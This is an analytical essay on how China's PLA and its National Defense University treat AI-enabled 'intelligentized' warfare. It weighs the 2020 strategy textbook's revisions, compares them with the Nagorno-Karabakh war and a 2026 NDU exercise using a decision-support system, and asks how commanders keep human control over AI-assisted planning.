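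This is close to the first of Li Minghai's three kinds of decision. But Zhang and Meng give machines some of the creative part, and they treat the art of command as something a system can accumulate and improve, whereas earlier armies had to rely on a few gifted individuals. Unlike Li, they never forecast that machines will make strategic decisions alone.

Zhang and Meng also describe soldiers, drones and command posts as a network of "cognitive nodes" that observe, assess threats and judge the situation without waiting for orders. If an attack disables a command post, the other nodes share information and maintain the basic cycle of understanding. Zhang and Meng don't specify whether a drone may also open fire after its command post is disabled.

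## From newspaper essays to the textbook and the classroom

Zhang and Meng can leave that question open because no officer has to act on a newspaper essay. Officers do have to act on the military strategic guidelines, which set the kind of war the whole PLA prepares for, and on combat regulations and outlines, which set how its units plan and fight. The Central Military Commission issued a new outline for joint operations in November 2020. A strategy textbook teaches officers how to think about war but contains no orders, so "teaching doctrine" is a fair name for it.

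Joel Wuthnow, of the American National Defense University, makes a similar distinction in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), calling the Chinese NDU's *Science of Military Strategy* "doctrinal teaching materials" rather than doctrine itself. Its authors probably had access to non-public documents, including the guidelines, and Wuthnow thinks they likely based some of their judgments on them. That makes the book worth reading closely, though an outsider can't tell which sentences reflect a decision by the commission and which are a professor's opinion.

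### Who writes the book and who studies it

Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then a deputy commandant of NDU, led the team that drafted the textbook's 2015 edition and revised it in May 2017 and August 2020. In 2020 the team included Major General Lou Yaoliang, deputy director of the university's National Security College, and two professors from its Military Strategy Research Office, Kang Wuchao and Cai Renzhao. One to three specialists wrote each chapter and the team coordinated the whole book, so more people worked on its text than on a signed essay. Li Minghai's center belongs to the college where Lou was deputy director. The team may well have known Li's work, but none of the passages Wuthnow quotes contain Li's phrase "algorithm game".

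The book is intended for senior officers. NDU trains commanders ranked senior colonel (just below general) and above, and has used earlier editions in its courses. AMS last published its own *Science of Military Strategy*, the book's main rival, in 2013 and may not publish another. PLA contacts have suggested to foreign researchers that NDU may now handle strategy while AMS concentrates on lower levels of war.

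Those lower levels have lagged behind. NDU's textbook on campaigns, *Science of Campaigns* (战役学), dates from 2006. In 2020 a student could read about intelligentization in the new strategy book but would learn how to run a campaign from a text 14 years older. Yuan Yun and co-authors would let AI do part of the planning and choose targets at the campaign level, so the old book left out much of what a future commander would need to know.

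### What changed between 2017 and 2020

The May 2017 edition of NDU's textbook already referred to intelligentization, five months before Xi's speech. NDU therefore didn't get the subject from the congress report, although the textbook covered it at much greater length afterward. The table lists the main differences Wuthnow found, with page numbers from the 2020 edition.

| Subject | May 2017 | August 2020 |
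|---|---|---|
| Size | 442 pages, 24 chapters | 452 pages, 25 chapters |
| Features of informationized local wars (p. 185) | No such section | New section, which mentions "intelligentized features" |
| Wartime political work (from p. 212) | No such section | New section |
| Major types of war operation (chapter 11) | Eight | Ten |
| Basic form of operations (pp. 264–267) | Integrated joint operations | Multi-domain integrated joint operations |
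| Navy equipment (p. 367) | Mechanized and informationized systems | Adds research on "intelligentized equipment" |
| Joint logistics | No chapter | New chapter, which covers unmanned and intelligentized support |

The authors' first reason for revising the book, given in the postscript (p. 452), is the "major trend" of the form of war shifting from informationization to intelligentization. They also wanted to cover the PLA's recent reforms and encourage new strategic theory. Taken alone, the first reason reads like an announcement of a new era.

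The body of the book is more cautiously worded than the postscript. Chapter 10, on war planning, states that the "intelligentized features of informationized local wars are becoming steadily more apparent" (p. 185). The wars are still described as informationized, and intelligentization is a feature of them. This wording is close to PLA Daily's in June 2019 and milder than the white paper's a month later.

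Most of the chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the capabilities to develop. In the navy chapter, the authors call for progress in research and development on a range of intelligentized equipment. A service that needs to develop such equipment doesn't yet have it in any quantity, so these passages describe a goal. The same is probably true of the "unmanned and intelligentized support capabilities" in the logistics chapter. The authors needed that chapter regardless of intelligentization, because the PLA had set up its Joint Logistic Support Force in September 2016, too late for the 2017 edition to cover.

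The new section on political work covers the Party's wartime efforts to keep troops united and motivated, control news, and break the enemy's resolve. According to the section, psychological warfare and attempts to make soldiers defect grow more intense in "informationized and intelligentized" wars. It proposes combining political work with network operations and making more use of social media such as WeChat and Weibo. NDU evidently expects soldiers' loyalty to keep mattering, since an army that expected machines to do nearly all the fighting would have less reason to worry about defectors.

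The change in the "basic operational form" (基本作战形式) matters most, because the guidelines rest partly on that judgment about how modern forces fight. The 2020 textbook describes multi-domain integrated joint operations as an "advanced stage" of joint operations, with close coordination across the land, sea, air, space, cyber, electromagnetic and cognitive domains. Li Minghai's definition of intelligentized war lists the same seven domains, if "intellectual" there means cognitive, but the textbook uses them to define a better kind of joint operation. Coordinating seven domains takes networks and shared data, which PLA theory assigns to informationization. AI could make the coordination faster, but the textbook's definition doesn't require it.

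### A turn in doctrine or an update

In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) describes the 2020 edition as a "decisive doctrinal turn" that makes intelligentized war the "dominant paradigm of future conflict". Four years earlier, Wuthnow concluded that the book offers useful new detail but is "not a fundamental rethinking" of China's military strategy.

They disagree less about China's abilities than these phrases suggest. Mayer accepts that export controls on chips, organizational habits and unsolved problems with autonomy will keep the PLA from gaining a decisive edge soon, and calls the book a "doctrinal bet". They disagree mainly about how much the authors changed their account of war.

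The postscript is the best evidence for a shift. The service chapters support it because the idea appears in most of them, which suggests it is more than a slogan. A university can also change how officers think without issuing orders. If every future senior commander learns that war is moving toward intelligentization, the lesson may shape budgets and promotions ten years later.

The book's structure, however, suggests that the team revising it did not see intelligentization as a new dominant paradigm, which would probably have received its own chapter. None of the 25 chapter titles mentions intelligentization. The only wholly new chapter is about logistics, and the most extensive revision in the part on building forces is to the chapter on the People's Armed Police, which reforms had reshaped. New sections on political work, strategic reconnaissance and maritime maneuver fill about ten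 pages. The whole book grew by only about that much, even with the added logistics chapter, so the team must have cut or condensed other material, but it didn't rebuild the book around AI.

Mayer also cites the textbook only as a whole, without page numbers, which makes the stronger claims hard to check. According to Mayer, the textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not as a reason to delegate. This is plausible for a Party army, and it would put the textbook at odds with Zhang and Meng's "cognitive nodes". But Mayer's source is an article by the American scholar M. Taylor Fravel, not a passage in the book. Mayer also claims that the PLA sees human-level general AI as an extension of intelligentization, but this claim can't be attributed to the textbook, which was published in 2020, because the source is a Chinese journal article from 2024.

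The 2020 textbook cites the binding "military strategic guidelines for the new era" as a reason for its revision. *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'* (Wuthnow and Fravel, 2022) reports that Chinese sources, including an official of the commission's Joint Staff Department, confirm a change of strategy in 2019. The revision therefore followed a real decision by the leadership, though the article's subtitle, "Some Change, More Continuity", suggests that the change was limited.

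In December 2024 two researchers at a Taiwanese defense institute, Chai and Hsieh, still described the PLA's guideline as winning informationized wars. In *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰* ("The development and challenges of China's military intelligentization"), they expected that progress in AI might lead the PLA to change this to winning intelligentized wars, or wars fought under intelligentized conditions. The guidelines are secret, so their description could be out of date. If it is right, the PLA's binding strategy had not yet shifted to intelligentized war four years after the textbook supposedly codified that shift.

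The 2020 edition is best read as an update that gives intelligentization a definite place within informationized war and predicts that its role will grow. It is fair to say that NDU's leading strategists "codified" the idea if that means they put it into a standard textbook, but the quoted passages do not support the claim that they made it the dominant account of war.

The difference matters because foreign governments plan against what they think Chinese doctrine contains. Mayer argues that the textbook validates the American program to link the sensors and forces of all services, as well as Japan's spending on automated systems and cyber defense. Those programs may be sound, but a list of what the PLA navy should research is weak evidence of what it will soon be able to do.

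### Nagorno-Karabakh as a test

The 2020 edition came out a few weeks before the Nagorno-Karabakh war began, so its wording can be tested against a conflict it could not have been written to fit. From late September to early November 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces over the territory and won, using drones that became famous for destroying tanks and air-defense launchers.

PLA Daily discussed the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia in a July 2021 essay on unmanned and counter-unmanned operations. Azerbaijan attacked air defenses and ground troops with reconnaissance drones, drones that could both find and strike targets, and drones that crashed into their targets. Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. The contributors noted that a defender against drones has a relatively wide choice of tools, including traditional air defense.

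A weapon can be unmanned without being intelligentized. Crews on the ground flew Azerbaijan's best-known drone, the Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2, by remote control, which protected the pilots but left the decision to fire with a person. Some of Azerbaijan's loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, could home in on a radar's signals without help, which is closer to what PLA writers mean by intelligentized.

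Li Minghai's three contrasts between the two kinds of war only partly fit this one. Machines did a large share of the killing, so the first contrast partly holds. But the war was hardly an algorithm game, because Azerbaijan's advantage came from having more and better drones against air defenses that were often old. People still made the decisions, and they also did much of the decisive fighting on the ground. Azerbaijani infantry reached the hilltop town of Shusha on foot through forests and ravines, and Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days of losing the town.

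The war also falls short of PLA Daily's own standard for a new form of war, which requires changes in weapons, organization and ways of fighting. Drones had changed the weapons and some of the tactics, but both armies still relied on ordinary infantry, armor and artillery units. It was an informationized war with intelligentized features, almost exactly as the authors had put it on page 185. This conclusion holds for two small armies in 2020. Large powers with the AI of 2026 could fight a war with much stronger intelligentized features, and at some point that description would no longer fit.

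### AI in wargames

Officers learn about future wars partly through wargames. Zhang Zhiwei, writing in Taiwan's naval journal, names two AI decision systems used in PLA wargaming, 战颅 ("War Skull") and 先知 ("Prophet"). Apart from their speed, Zhang worries most about their ability to infer the missing parts of an incomplete picture of the battlefield. Taiwan's navy counts on hiding its forces so that they survive the first attacks, and a system that can work out where hidden ships are likely to be would undermine that plan.

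A wargame is a good place to train such a system because the simulation records every unit's actual position, so each guess can be scored. It is a less reliable test of whether the system would work in a war. The simulated Taiwanese ships behave as the PLA's modelers think they would, so a system may become excellent at predicting behavior that fits the modelers' assumptions but not the behavior of real ships. The shortage of peacetime data that Yuan Yi and co-authors describe makes this problem worse.

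Zhang describes PLA wargaming in general, so the two systems are weak evidence of what NDU's own students use.

### The 2026 command exercise

In June 2026, People's Daily Online republished a direct report from NDU by Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry. It described a command exercise in which students at the university's Joint Operations College faced a "Blue" force, the PLA's usual name for the enemy side. Blue launched a surprise attack with troops and firepower. Using a database of tactics and a decision-support system that the college had built, the students quickly went through the whole process from reconnaissance to a command decision.

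Iida places Li Shijiang, who co-wrote the July 2018 essay on intelligent technology, at the same college. Eight years later, students there practiced with such technology in at least one exercise. The essay may not have led to the system, since by then institutions across the PLA had orders to develop intelligentization.

The article's headline is a call to carry on the spirit of "Kangda" and forge an intelligentized vanguard. Kangda was the Party's officer school in the war against Japan, and NDU counts it among its forerunners. The school opened in June 1936, so the article came out in the month of its 90th anniversary, which may explain the timing. Although the article is publicity, it is good evidence that the system and the database exist, because a college is unlikely to invent a system that its own students would know didn't exist. It is also good evidence that NDU wants the public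 to associate its teaching with AI. It is poor evidence that the system works well, because a newspaper celebrating an anniversary has no reason to report a failure.

Fast decisions can still be bad ones, so to learn whether the system helps, the college would have to give the same scenario to students without it and compare the quality of the plans as well as the time taken. Blue would have to be free to hide, deceive and jam, and some of the runs would have to end in defeat. Even then, the result would apply only to the exercise hall, where communications work and nobody is tired or afraid.

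The tactics database lets an inexperienced officer find a sensible response in minutes, which is useful in teaching. But if many officers draw on it, their responses will start to look alike, and an enemy who studies PLA exercises or steals the database could predict them.

The students' reliance on the system matters more for teaching than their speed. In PLA Daily in October 2026, Yang Lan, whose institution is unknown, recommended that people set the direction of a joint operation, machines work through the options, and people decide. Software would sort information, compare plans quantitatively, draft standard procedures and warn of risks. Only commanders could finalize a key plan, make major changes to it or deploy core forces.

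Yang describes machine intelligence as always a tool and an assistant. Yet the same essay opens with the claim that AI has long since outgrown the role of an external aid and become part of the combat system itself. Both can be true in principle, because something built into a system may still be subordinate to the people who run it, but they are harder to combine in training. An officer who has only ever planned with the software may keep the formal right to overrule it but lack the practice to plan without it, and would be in trouble as soon as an enemy cut the connection. The college could guard against this by running some of its exercises with the system switched off.
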